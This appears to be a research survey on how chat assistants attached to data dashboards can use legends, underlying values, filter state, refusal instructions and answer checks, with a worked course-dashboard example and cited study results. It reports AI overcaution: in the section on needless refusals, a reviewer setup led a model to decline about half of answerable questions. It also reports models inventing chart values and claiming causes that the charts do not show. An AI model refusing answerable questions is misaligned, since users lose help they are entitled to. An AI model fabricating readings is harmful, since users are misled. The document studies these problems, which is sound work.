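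Students who were weaker at managing their own learning asked for clarification and reassurance, while stronger ones asked about technical aspects and wanted strategies suited to them. Uzun and colleagues found the assistant's explanations clear and reliable. It was less good at giving personal advice, answering emotionally charged questions and combining several pieces of data into one answer.

A legend cannot fix most of those weaknesses. On the course dashboard, a student might ask, "Am I falling behind because I missed that deadline?" The assistant can find the meaning of the red outline in the record, but to respond well it also has to compare the hours across the four weeks, avoid claiming a cause that the chart does not show, and notice that the student is worried. A student who only wants to know what the blue bars are is much easier to help, and Uzun and colleagues think assistants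 may be especially valuable to the weaker students who ask for such clarification.

In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (Deriyeva and Paassen, 2025), 12 university educators compared a dashboard on its own, the same dashboard with explanations by human teachers, and the dashboard with explanations by a language model. The educators significantly preferred the model's explanations of a student's skills and its general recommendations on how to continue with the course.

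Educators may prefer an explanation that is inaccurate. They know the subject and may notice a false statement about it, but they could easily approve a fluent explanation that swaps two colours if they don't check it against the chart. The explanations were also rated by educators, not by the students who would rely on them. The ratings show that experienced teachers find this kind of text acceptable, which is useful to know before adding it to a dashboard, but they do not show how often the text describes the display incorrectly.

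### A test of the legend alone

An experiment to measure what written colour codes contribute would have to change only the codes and keep the model, the questions and the rest of the prompt the same. Earlier comparisons changed more than the codes. Bursztyn and colleagues compared a model that had learned the colours as text with different models that were shown the chart, and the study of Diana compared an assistant with a paper guide.

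A cleaner test on the course dashboard could put each question to the same model four times, with the same screenshot but a different record each time.

| Version | Record that accompanies the screenshot |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Everything except the meanings of the colours and the outline |
| C | The complete record |
| D | The complete record, but with orange and blue swapped |

Comparing B with C shows the effect of the legend entries, and comparing A with B shows the effect of everything else in the record, such as the axes and the list of what the chart does not show. Version D tests whether the model relies on the record or on the screen. If the model answers that the student studied less than the class in weeks 1 and 3, it has followed the false record over the correct legend on the screen. A fifth version could put the content of C into ordinary sentences to separate the effect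 of format from that of content, which the globe experiment could not do.

The legend entries should help most with questions about the red outline, which the screenshot does not explain, and somewhat with questions about the bar colours, which a strong model can often interpret without them. They should make no difference to a question about the student's hours in week 5. If answers to that question also improved, the cause would be something other than knowing the colours, perhaps that models generally answer more carefully when the prompt is detailed.

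Such an experiment need not be large. Suppose that adding the legend entries corrects 14 percent of the answers and spoils 4 percent, for a net gain of 10 percentage points. The two versions then differ on 18 percent of the questions. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of questions has to be about

n = (1.96√0.18 + 0.84√(0.18 − 0.10²))² / 0.10² ≈ 139.

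The 139 questions needed are only slightly more than the 125 in the globe experiment, but they would have to come from many different dashboards, because questions about one chart would mostly show how well the model reads that chart. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more questions. If the entries corrected 7 percent of the answers and introduced errors into 2 percent, the same formula gives about 280.

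## Supplying the values and the current filters

The record for the course dashboard explains what an orange bar stands for, but not how high any bar is or which weeks are on the screen. If a student asks "What is my average?", the assistant needs the hours, from either the screenshot or the data, and the weeks the student has chosen to see.

### One question under two filters

Let h(w) be the student's hours in week w, and let F be the set of weeks that the filter leaves on the screen. The average is

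average = (1/|F|) × Σ h(w), summed over the weeks in F,

where |F| is the number of weeks in F. The metadata record explains that the orange bars show h, the data supplies the numbers, and the dashboard state supplies F. Changing only F gives these results.

| Weeks on the screen | Student's average | Average of the class medians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

Even if the assistant reads every colour correctly, it will answer 5.0 if the student has filtered the view to weeks 1 to 3 and it ignores the filter. That figure is right for all four weeks but doesn't match the three orange bars on the screen. The assistant would also report that the student was below the class on average, when they were above it in the weeks shown.

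Filters are common on published dashboards. For *DashboardQA*, Kartha, Masry and colleagues (2025) collected 112 interactive dashboards from Tableau's public website and found drop-down menus on 92 percent of them, with an average of more than two per dashboard. They chose dashboards for their interactivity, so the figure for ordinary ones may be lower. They gave AI agents 405 questions, most of which required at least two different views of a dashboard. The agents had to set the filters themselves with a mouse, and the best one, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 39 percent correctly. A chatbot beside a dashboard has an easier task, because the user has often set the filters already and the software only has to pass them to the chatbot.

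### GPT-4 with and without the data

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, Bendeck and Stasko (2024) asked GPT-4 with vision 629 questions about 47 bar charts and 5 line charts, first with only the chart image and then with the image and the chart's dataset. GPT-4 answered 31 percent correctly without the data and 87 percent with it.

To get credit for a question, GPT-4 had to answer it correctly on three separate runs, and a numerical answer had to be within 5 percent of the true value. For a bar showing four hours, that allows answers from 3.8 to 4.2. The table shows the results by type of task. Its rows add up to more than 629, so some questions must belong to more than one type.

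| Task | Questions | Correct with data | Correct without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a new value, such as a difference | 125 | 96% | 7% |
| Look up a single item | 193 | 93% | 23% |
| Find the highest or lowest | 267 | 87% | 52% |
| Compare items | 25 | 84% | 44% |
| Combine several of these | 70 | 69% | 37% |

Without the data, GPT-4 did worst when it needed precise numbers. Calculations were hardest because a misread bar makes the result wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Finding the tallest bar or comparing two bars requires only a rough judgement of height, so GPT-4 lost less accuracy on those tasks. In a separate test, it could not read the height of Japan's bar on a chart but correctly counted the bars shorter than Thailand's.

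On the course dashboard, a model like this might correctly identify week 3 as the student's best week but give the wrong number of hours for it. The legend would help it find the orange bars in both cases, but not measure them more accurately.

### What newer models can read from the image

Bendeck and Stasko ran their test in early 2024, and newer models read charts much better. In *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (Yang and Chen, 2025), GPT-5 and GPT-4o attempted 107 questions that GPT-4 with vision had got wrong. GPT-5 was generally 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o. The researchers gave the models no datasets, and they listed Bendeck and Stasko's value-lookup questions among tests that still needed repeating.

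Two studies from June 2026 come closer to repeating the image-only half. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) wrote 53 new multiple-choice questions about 12 new charts, modelled on a standard test of how well people read charts. They asked each question 120 times with the options in different orders. Gemini 3 Flash answered 94 percent correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 80 percent. Picking the nearest of four options requires less precision than giving a number within 5 percent, so these scores do not show that the models would now pass Bendeck and Stasko's marking if given only the image.

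Strong models can still fail completely on one kind of reading. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero when asked for the value of one segment in a stacked bar chart, where random guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 95 percent and Gemini 100 percent. A score below chance suggests that Claude made the same mistake each time. It could still use the segments for some purposes, since it was right 94 percent of the time on a question about relative values in the same type of chart.

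Familiar data can also make a model look better at reading charts than it is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, compared the standard test, whose charts mostly match real-world facts, with a version that uses random data. Private figures, such as a student's study hours, are more like the random data. At the lowest reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 fell from 80 percent on the standard test to 66 on the random data, Claude Opus 4.7 from 95 to 89 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from almost 100 to 93. When the researchers asked for an explanation with each answer, GPT-5.5 rose to 88 percent on the random data.

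A current model may therefore read a simple chart such as the course dashboard well enough without the table. Supplying the values should help more with crowded charts, stacked segments and questions that need an exact figure. It may also prevent some fabricated readings. *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) compares how well models check scientific claims against tables and against charts. In a sample of five chart failures by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, the model mostly invented values or items that were not in the chart.

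A chart description that omits the values is a poor substitute for them. In one condition, Yang and Chen replaced the general instructions with a description of the chart's type, axes, legend and style. Accuracy did not improve, and GPT-5's errors on numerical questions grew. GPT-5 had written the descriptions and had been told not to include values or link one part of the chart to another, so a description could list the colours in a legend but not which bars they belonged to. The experiment therefore did not test a record like the one for the course dashboard.

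### Calculating the answer from a dataset

An assistant that has the data does not need to estimate anything from the picture. *Integrating Natural Language Interfaces into Data Visualizations with Trustworthiness Scores*, by Jobst, Atzberger and colleagues, describes a framework in which the model answers by writing and running code. The framework is meant for fairly simple charts on public websites, such as those of news organisations and health agencies. The designer supplies two files, the dataset and a prompt that contains the chart's specification.

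Their example is a map of unemployment in US states in 2020. An answer takes five steps:

1. The designer's prompt explains the columns of the dataset and gives a sample row, in which Nebraska's rate is 4.2 percent. It also describes the visual encoding in one line: the colour scale represents the column called "value".
2. A reader asks which states had the highest unemployment.
3. The model classifies the question as one of nine types, in this case finding an extreme value.
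4. It writes Python code to search the dataset, and the software runs the code.
5. The model writes an answer and attaches instructions for the map, such as which states to highlight. The web page shows the answer beside a "trustworthiness score".

For the course dashboard, the model would write code to add up the "student" column and divide by the number of rows. Arithmetic errors such as adding 6, 4, 7 and 3 to get 21 should disappear, because the code does the sum.

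The current filters are harder to supply than the values. The designer uploads the dataset and the prompt before anyone opens the chat, so neither includes filters the reader sets later. Code that averages the whole column would return 5.0 even if the student were looking at only three weeks. This matters little for a map with no filters, but a dashboard with filters would also have to send its current settings with each question.

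The prompt's description of the colours is also incomplete, because it links the colour scale to unemployment without specifying whether dark means high or low. If a reader asks why a state is pale, the model can look up the state's rate but has to guess how the rate relates to the shade. Adding a sentence to the prompt that defines the direction of the scale would fix this.

Jobst and colleagues did not test the framework on users or report how often its answers were correct. The trustworthiness score comes from a separate test, in which GPT-4o answered 53 questions about charts three times each. If GPT-4o had been right on 90 percent of the questions about extreme values, every answer of that type would show 90 percent. With nine types, each has only about six questions on average. The score also depends on the type of question, not on the individual answer, so "5.0" would get the same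 score whether the student was looking at three weeks or four. The researchers write that they do not know how well the scores apply to other tasks or more complex charts.

### Reconstructing what is on the screen

*TwinBI* describes a system designed to keep the chat and the dashboard synchronised. It logs six kinds of action: switching tabs, showing or hiding a series through the legend, adding or removing a filter for the whole dashboard, and turning on or off a filter that is set by clicking in one chart and applies to others. It also tracks which chart the user has selected and how far they have drilled down, for example from years to months.

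On the course dashboard, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The student filters the view to weeks 1 to 3, and the software adds this action to the log.
2. The student clicks "class median" in the legend, which hides the blue bars. The software logs that too.
3. The student asks, "What is my average?" The chat sends the question along with the active tab, the selected chart and the recent actions.
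4. The software combines these with the earlier conversation to work out the current view: three weeks, with only the student's bars showing.
5. A language model interprets the question against that view and requests the data through a layer of agreed definitions, which specifies how to calculate each measure.
6. The model receives the result, 5.7, and writes the answer.

The order matters because a model that interpreted "my average" before the software had worked out the view might query all four weeks and mention the filter only in its answer. "Your average for weeks 1 to 3 is 5.0 hours" would then appear to be filtered, although the figure was the average for all four weeks.

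TwinBI's developers tested it on 30 questions about a retail dashboard. An AI agent using GPT-5-mini tried each question twice, once using only the dashboard and once using TwinBI's chat as well. The agent had at most 30 steps per question.

| | Dashboard alone | With TwinBI |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 43% (13 of 30) | 63% (19 of 30) |
| Ran out of steps | 40% (12 of 30) | 10% (3 of 30) |
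| Average steps per question | 16.5 | 6.9 |

Most of the gain seems to have come from finishing more questions. Of the questions it finished, the agent got 13 of 18 right with the dashboard alone and 19 of 27 right with TwinBI, about 70 percent in both cases. In one example, the agent had to set a quarter, click on a department and point at a mark to read its growth rate. With the dashboard alone, it spent its steps moving the pointer around the chart, but with TwinBI it asked the chat and got the answer in one turn. TwinBI may still have improved accuracy, because the questions that the agent finished only with TwinBI may have been harder.

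The test also cannot isolate the effect of the log, because TwinBI gave the agent a chat, direct access to the data and agreed definitions as well as the reconstructed view. A comparison with the same chat but no log would show how many answers went wrong because the assistant did not know the filters.

Five people also tried the system on three tasks. In the hardest, they averaged 49 clicks and about five chat questions. They usually found the right view first, then used the chat to clarify or summarise it. The clicks therefore contained most of the information the assistant needed about the view, and a chat transcript would not have included it.

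An assistant can also read the state directly from the dashboard. In *SHACLens*, Steinparz, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for finding errors in large collections of linked data at a pharmaceutical company. Its chat, which used GPT-4.1, can retrieve the data and the user's selection from the application, and can change the selection. In a case study on a dataset with 5,203 faulty entries, the chat explained one type of error to an analyst and drafted a correction, which the analyst reviewed. The researchers did not measure the chat's accuracy, but they report that it occasionally hallucinated.

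Other systems vary these designs. *A Chat Assistant for Software Exploration in a 3D Software Visualization* (2026) describes an assistant that receives selected parts of the application's state as context. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) presents a tool that takes the existing filters from the chart specification and adds new ones based on the user's selections and request.

Reading the current state is simpler than replaying a log, and missed events don't affect it. If a log records the filter on weeks 1 to 3 but misses its removal, every later answer will leave out week 4. But a log can show what "before" means when a student who has just changed the filter asks "Was my average higher before?" A dashboard could use the current state for most answers and the log for questions about earlier views.

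### Wrong answers from correct values

The model can still write the wrong query. Suppose the student is looking at weeks 1 to 3, but the model's code selects weeks less than 3 instead of weeks up to 3. The model will average 6 and 4 and answer 5.0, the same wrong answer it would give if it ignored the filter. *TwinBI* lists choosing the wrong data fields and carrying filters over incorrectly among the errors that users may need to trace, so it lets them see the database query behind each chart.

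Aggregation, the step that turns many rows into one plotted value, is another source of error. Suppose the class had five students who studied 2, 4, 6, 7 and 16 hours in week 4. The blue bar shows the median, 6, but the mean is 7. An assistant that takes the mean of the raw rows will report 7 hours for "the class" and contradict the chart. Averaging the four weekly medians is also different from finding the median of all the students' hours over the four weeks. Agreed definitions in the software help prevent these errors, as does an entry in the metadata record explaining what the blue bars summarise.

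Numbers can also be harder to interpret than a picture. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet artificial datasets as numbers, as scatter plots or as both, and asked for the main patterns. With a correct plot, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to count four or five clusters correctly as it was without one, and Claude was at least 1.7 times as likely. Adding the numbers to a correct plot sometimes made the answers worse. On one set of curved data, Claude recognised the curve 3.7 times as often from the plot alone as from the plot and the numbers together.

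Tartaglini and colleagues found a similar split in three small open-weight models. Two of them did much better on questions about one or a few points when the prompt included the correct coordinates. On questions about correlations, clusters and outliers among 16 to 128 points, the coordinates lowered the accuracy of all three. Neither study tested models that could run code, which might find such patterns more reliably. The choice probably matters little for a dashboard with a few bars, but the assistant may need the image as well as the data for a dense scatter plot.

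If the assistant receives both an image of the dashboard and its values, the two have to match. Li and colleagues also paired datasets with misleading plots. In 800 trials on clusters, the models mentioned the mismatch only seven times, and they did worse than with the data alone. A stale screenshot sent with fresh data would create the same mismatch, so the software should capture the image, the values and the filters at the same moment.

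Correct values do not explain why something happened. "Why did my hours fall?" refers to a drop from 7 to 3 if week 4 is on screen, and a drop from 6 to 4 if only the first two weeks are. The dashboard state shows which drop the student means, but the data does not contain the cause, and an assistant may still blame the missed deadline. TwinBI's command for summarising the current view restricts the summary to what the view supports and requires a warning when the evidence is too weak. Three of the five people in its user study tried the command.

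### When a user asks about "the red one"

An assistant with the data and the filters can answer some questions, but not all, without the colours. If a student asks "How many hours did I study in week 4?", it can find the answer, three, in the table without knowing that the bar is orange.

Users also refer to what they see. Suppose the student asks, "How many hours was the red one?" The assistant needs the record to interpret the red outline, and the data to find week 3 and its seven hours. It also needs to know the current filter, because if the view showed only weeks 1 and 2, no red outline would appear.

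Bendeck and Stasko found that supplying the dataset did not remove errors of this kind. GPT-4 misread even fairly clear colour legends, and it repeated the mistakes on all three runs with or without the data, because the data did not record which colour stood for what. With the data, GPT-4 beat an older system built specifically for chart questions in every category except questions that looked up an item by its colour or another visible feature. The older system extracted the chart's visual encodings as well as its data. Bendeck and Stasko withheld those encodings from GPT-4 to test how well it could interpret them itself. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence that written encodings would have closed the gap.

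Mentioning colours also makes the chatbot's answer more useful. "The value of student where flag_2 is true is 7" is correct but of little use to someone looking at a chart. "You studied for seven hours in week 3, the week with the red outline" lets the student find the bar and check its height.

A chart specification with clear field names can supply the same meanings without a separate record.

Colours can change while someone is using a dashboard, so the assistant needs both the record and the current state. Many dashboards fade the other bars to grey when a user selects one. The student might click on week 3 and then ask what the grey bars are. The record has no entry for grey, so the assistant can answer only if it knows that week 3 is selected and that the software fades everything outside the selection. If the student has hidden the class median, which is shown in blue, an answer that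 mentions "the blue bars" refers to something no longer on the screen.

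## Declining unanswerable questions and checking answers against the chart

The designer of the course dashboard can list everything its chart shows, namely the student's weekly hours, the class median and missed deadlines. An assistant that is given this list and told it is complete can reply that anything else is not displayed. This covers questions the designer never thought of, which the "Not shown" entry in the dashboard's record can never fully do.

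The model still has to compare each question with the list. It might answer from general knowledge about something the list leaves out, or it might apply the list too strictly. For example, a student who asks "How many hours did I study in total?" wants a number that no bar shows, but the four orange bars add up to 20, so the model would not need to refuse.

### Two questions for the course dashboard

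Suppose the student asks, "How did I do in the exam?" The instruction for such questions could be:

> If the dashboard does not show what the user asks for and you cannot calculate it from what is shown, say that it is not displayed and name what is displayed. Do not estimate it.

A good reply would be: "This dashboard does not show exam marks. It shows your weekly study hours, the class median and missed deadlines." The ban on estimates matters because students who study less tend to do worse in exams, and a model could use that to infer a poor result from three hours of study in week 4. The reply should also cover only what the dashboard shows, since the university may well hold the marks elsewhere. If the student asked about week 4 and a filter had hidden it, the assistant should mention the filter.

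A second student asks, "Why did I fall behind in week 3?" Everything in this question is on the list, so the list cannot reveal the problem. The assistant needs the values, which show that the student studied seven hours that week and the class median was six. The instruction has to be different:

> Before you answer, check the question's assumptions against the values in the current view. Correct any false assumption first. Give a cause only if the dashboard shows one.

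The reply could be: "You studied more than the class median in week 3, seven hours against six. You did miss a deadline that week, but the dashboard does not show why." It mentions the deadline because the student may have meant that by "fall behind". A model could also misuse a correct legend entry for the red outline, by accepting the premise that the student fell behind and wrongly blaming the missed deadline.

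### Whether instructions to decline work

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three small open-weight models 900 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Of these, 188 had false premises. One instruction to the models was to refuse if the image did not contain enough evidence, and to explain why. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

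| Model | No instruction | Instruction before the question | Instruction after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 |

The instruction helped every model, but even in the best result, the model still answered a fifth of the unanswerable questions. Which of the two positions for the instruction worked better depended on the model, so a designer would have to test both.

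A refusal does not prove that the model detected what was missing. A vaguer instruction, to refuse anything that should not be answered, raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate to 55 percent, well above the rate for the instruction about evidence. Even an instruction about harmful requests raised it to 27 percent, although none of the questions was harmful. A reply can also refuse and still give a guess, as a chatbot would if it told a student "the dashboard does not show why, but you were probably tired." When the evidence instruction came after the question, 8 percent of Qwen's replies both refused and answered.

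Every question in that comparison was unanswerable, so it cannot show how many good answers the instruction would prevent. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) measured both effects. They took questions with known answers and made about half unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or adding a contradiction. The table gives percentages for 553 science questions with images.

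| Set-up | GPT-5: answerable, correct | GPT-5: unanswerable, declined | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answerable, correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: unanswerable, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to decline | 68.3 | 4.9 | 60.7 | 1.2 |
| Stronger instruction | 61.8 | 37.2 | 59.7 | 41.7 |
| Permission, plus a reviewer | 53.6 | 61.7 | 38.2 | 82.9 |

Permission to decline had almost no effect on its own. The stronger instruction stated consequences for wrong answers. In the last row, a second copy of the model reviewed each answer and could replace it with "I don't know".

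A simple alternative was to ask for a confidence score from one to five with each answer. When the prompt gave only the ordinary permission to decline, this raised the share of unanswerable questions declined to 39 percent for GPT-5 and 27 percent for Claude. It also lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by about 6 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need training in when to decline, rather than better prompts or more reviewers. Their own results suggest that prompts help more than this conclusion implies. With the stronger instruction, Claude declined about 40 percent more of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by only one point. But it still answered more than half of the questions it should have declined.

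They also found that models declined when evidence was absent but tried to reconcile contradictory evidence. This suggests that the exam question is the easier of the two course dashboard questions. When a question uses "fall behind" about a student who was ahead, a model may interpret the red outline in a way that makes both true.

Different kinds of unanswerable question may also need different treatment. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted the internal features associated with declining to answer in a small model. This worked best when the question did not fit the image or the answer options did not fit the question, and less well when the correct option was missing. Most dashboard makers rent their models and cannot adjust them this way, but they can test questions about missing information separately from questions with false premises.

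### The cost of needless refusals

The reviewer made Claude far more cautious, even with answerable questions. The published rates imply that Claude declined about half of them, compared with roughly 5 percent under the stronger instruction alone.

Some of those refusals replaced wrong answers. If 90 of every 100 questions to a dashboard assistant have an answer, and Claude's rates from this test apply, the approximate results would be as follows.

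| Out of 100 questions | Permission to decline | Permission, plus a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 | 34 |
| Correct refusals | 0 | 8 |
| Refusals of answerable questions | 0 | 45 |
| Wrong or unsupported answers | 45 | 12 |

The reviewer prevents 33 bad answers and loses about 20 good ones. That could be worthwhile on a hospital dashboard, where someone might act on a wrong figure, but it would not be on the course dashboard. Claude got only 61 percent of the hard science questions right without a reviewer, while a current model should get most questions about eight labelled bars right. A reviewer that refused as often on the course dashboard would mainly reject correct answers, and students told "I don't know" about plainly visible bars would probably stop asking.

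Adding a reviewer does not always reduce accuracy on answerable questions. GPT-5 declined 53 percent of the unanswerable questions when its reviewer could send an answer back for revision, for up to three rounds, and the prompt included the stronger instruction. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 61.8 percent, the same as with the stronger instruction alone. The same setup did not improve Claude's result, which stayed at 38 percent.

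### Correcting a summary before the user sees it

Users also ask for summaries, and refusing a whole summary because one sentence is wrong would make little sense. *ChartInsighter* (Fen Wang, Bomiao Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks and repairs summaries of time-series line charts.

The researchers first had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, summarise 20 charts from real datasets. The models received each chart's data and Vega-Lite specification, but no image. The researchers found 199 errors in 1,083 sentences and sorted them into ten types. The examples below are invented for the course dashboard.

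| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend direction | 22.1% | "Your hours rose in week 4." |
| Omitted detail | 22.1% | "Your hours fell overall", with no mention of the seven hours in week 3 |
| Extremum | 12.6% | "Your hours peaked in week 1." |
| Junk description | 12.1% | "Some weeks were busier than others." |
| Relation between series | 10.0% | "In week 3 your hours rose while the class median fell." |
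| Sense of proportion | 9.1% | "The class median soared in week 3", when it rose by one hour |
| Range | 4.0% | "Your hours fell from week 1 to week 3." |
| False cycle | 3.5% | "The class median rises every other week." |
| Numerical value | 3.0% | "You averaged six hours." |
| Stability | 1.5% | "Your hours were steady." |

About a third of these errors were omissions or junk, which make a response less useful but need not make it false. The researchers found no errors in statements about titles, labels and axes, which the models had received in writing. That fits the idea that a model can repeat written metadata reliably, though the test had no comparison group without the specification. The false statements were about patterns in the data, which legends do not contain.

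ChartInsighter produces a summary in four steps:

1. Software cuts each line into segments at its main peaks and troughs and calculates statistics for each segment, such as its highest and lowest values. GPT-4 then describes each line from these statistics.
2. GPT-4 compares the lines three times, and the system keeps the description that recurs most often. Software checks whether the lines cross and which one is higher in each period.
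3. One GPT-4 agent writes a draft and another looks for missing points, for up to five rounds.
4. GPT-4 looks for doubtful sentences in the summary, analyses them again and replaces those that do not match the new analysis.

The last step checks for only two types of error, extremum and proportion, because cutting the line into segments tends to cause them. If the software treated weeks 1 and 2 of the course chart as one segment, the highest value in that segment would be six, and the summary might wrongly place the student's peak hours in week 1. The check should find the seven hours in week 3. In the researchers' own example, it corrected Apple's maximum from 1.48 to 3.38.

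To test the system, they collected 75 more charts and had six people mark the errors in every sentence of three competing summaries. The full set, including reference summaries that people wrote or edited, has 2,693 sentences.

| System | Errors per sentence | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChartInsighter | 0.14 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.48 | 2.86 |
| VL2NL, an earlier system | 1.63 | 1.70 |

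ChartInsighter made about 70 percent fewer errors per sentence than GPT-4, the model it is built on. The comparison with VL2NL is less fair, because VL2NL was not designed to describe trends and lost marks for leaving them out. The researchers do not break down the error rates by type, so some of the improvement over GPT-4 may come from fewer omissions rather than fewer false statements. They also did not test the system without its final check. In their first study, the four models averaged 0.18 errors per sentence, close to ChartInsighter's rate, although on different charts.

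The median summary took 87 seconds, which is too slow for a chat but acceptable for a summary that the dashboard prepares in advance. A newer model would probably need fewer rounds.

Some errors still get through, so the system helps the reader look for them. When the reader points at a sentence that mentions data, the system highlights the matching part of the chart. Fen Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary journalist who notices that a "sharp" decline in British emissions was mild compared with the American one.

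### Highlighting the cell behind an answer

Neurodegen-Vis, a dashboard for data about people with Parkinson's disease, applies the same idea to a chatbot. Grabner, Waldert and colleagues describe it in *Privacy-Preserving Visual Exploration of Healthcare Data with a Language Model Integration*. The dashboard's main display is a heatmap, a grid in which each cell shows the correlation between two measurements. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that one measurement tends to fall as the other rises.

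The chatbot uses GPT-4o-mini. It receives all the correlations, a description of each measurement and a file that explains the dashboard's charts and controls, but not the patients' records. Together, these inputs amount to a visual metadata record with values. When a cell would help to answer a question, the model names the two measurements. The software checks that both names exist, then highlights the cell where they meet.

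The paper shows the chatbot giving two different answers to the same question, which is the kind of discrepancy this design can expose. When a user asks for the correlation between age and a language score, the chatbot answers −0.413 in a printed example but −0.366 in a screenshot. The highlighted cell in the screenshot shows −0.37, which is −0.366 rounded.

The cause of the difference is unknown. The dashboard displays 100 artificial records that imitate data from about 50 patients, and software generates them with random noise to protect privacy. A fresh set of records would have slightly different correlations. For a correlation r calculated from n records, the typical random variation is about

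(1 − r²)/√n = (1 − 0.366²)/√100 ≈ 0.09,

so a new set could easily move the figure by 0.05. But Grabner and colleagues do not mention having regenerated the data. A later project report, *Demonstrator of Visualization Components for Sequences, Networks, Text, and High-Dimensional Data* (Schreck, Lengauer and colleagues, 2025), does not mention it either, and its screenshot of the dashboard still shows −0.37. The caption of the printed example refers to "the real data", although the text describes all the figures as synthetic, so −0.413 might come from the patients themselves. The model might also have invented it. A slip to a neighbouring cell is less likely, because no cell for age shows −0.41.

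A reader who saw only the chat would have no reason to doubt −0.413, because its sign and size are plausible. With the cell highlighted beside the chat, anyone who looked would see two different numbers and know to ask which was right.

Software could make this comparison for the reader. Since the model already names the cell, the program could look up the cell's value and hold back any answer that gives a different number. On the course dashboard, the same check would catch a claim about the student's hours in week 5, because there would be no bar to name.

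### When the highlight is right and the explanation is wrong

In the screenshot, the chatbot gives the correct number for the correct cell, then adds that it indicates "a potential decline in language abilities with age". The cell shows only that older patients tended to score lower than younger ones. Older and younger patients may differ in other ways, such as schooling, and a correlation across patients does not show that anyone's language got worse. Grabner and colleagues write that users can always verify what the chatbot tells them, but users could not verify the claim about decline from this dashboard.

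In another screenshot, a histogram uses colour to show patients' diagnoses, and its legend includes "possible dementia" and "probable dementia". When asked what the diagnosis feature is, the chatbot lists mild impairment, no impairment and dementia. It may have repeated a written description that does not match the categories on the screen. The software can highlight only heatmap cells, so it would not have drawn attention to the mismatch.

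Even a well-placed highlight helps only people who look at it and think about what it shows. Many people may not do this, since the beginners in Lee and colleagues' study of chart-making rarely tried to verify anything. A highlight makes checking easier, but it could also make a wrong explanation look better supported than it is. Grabner and colleagues warn that users may rely too heavily on the chatbot, but did not test whether highlighting changes this.

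On the course dashboard, highlighting both week 3 bars would let the second student see that the orange one is taller. The student who asked about the exam is harder to help this way, because the dashboard has nothing about the exam to highlight. The assistant can only list what the dashboard shows and let the student compare the list with the screen.
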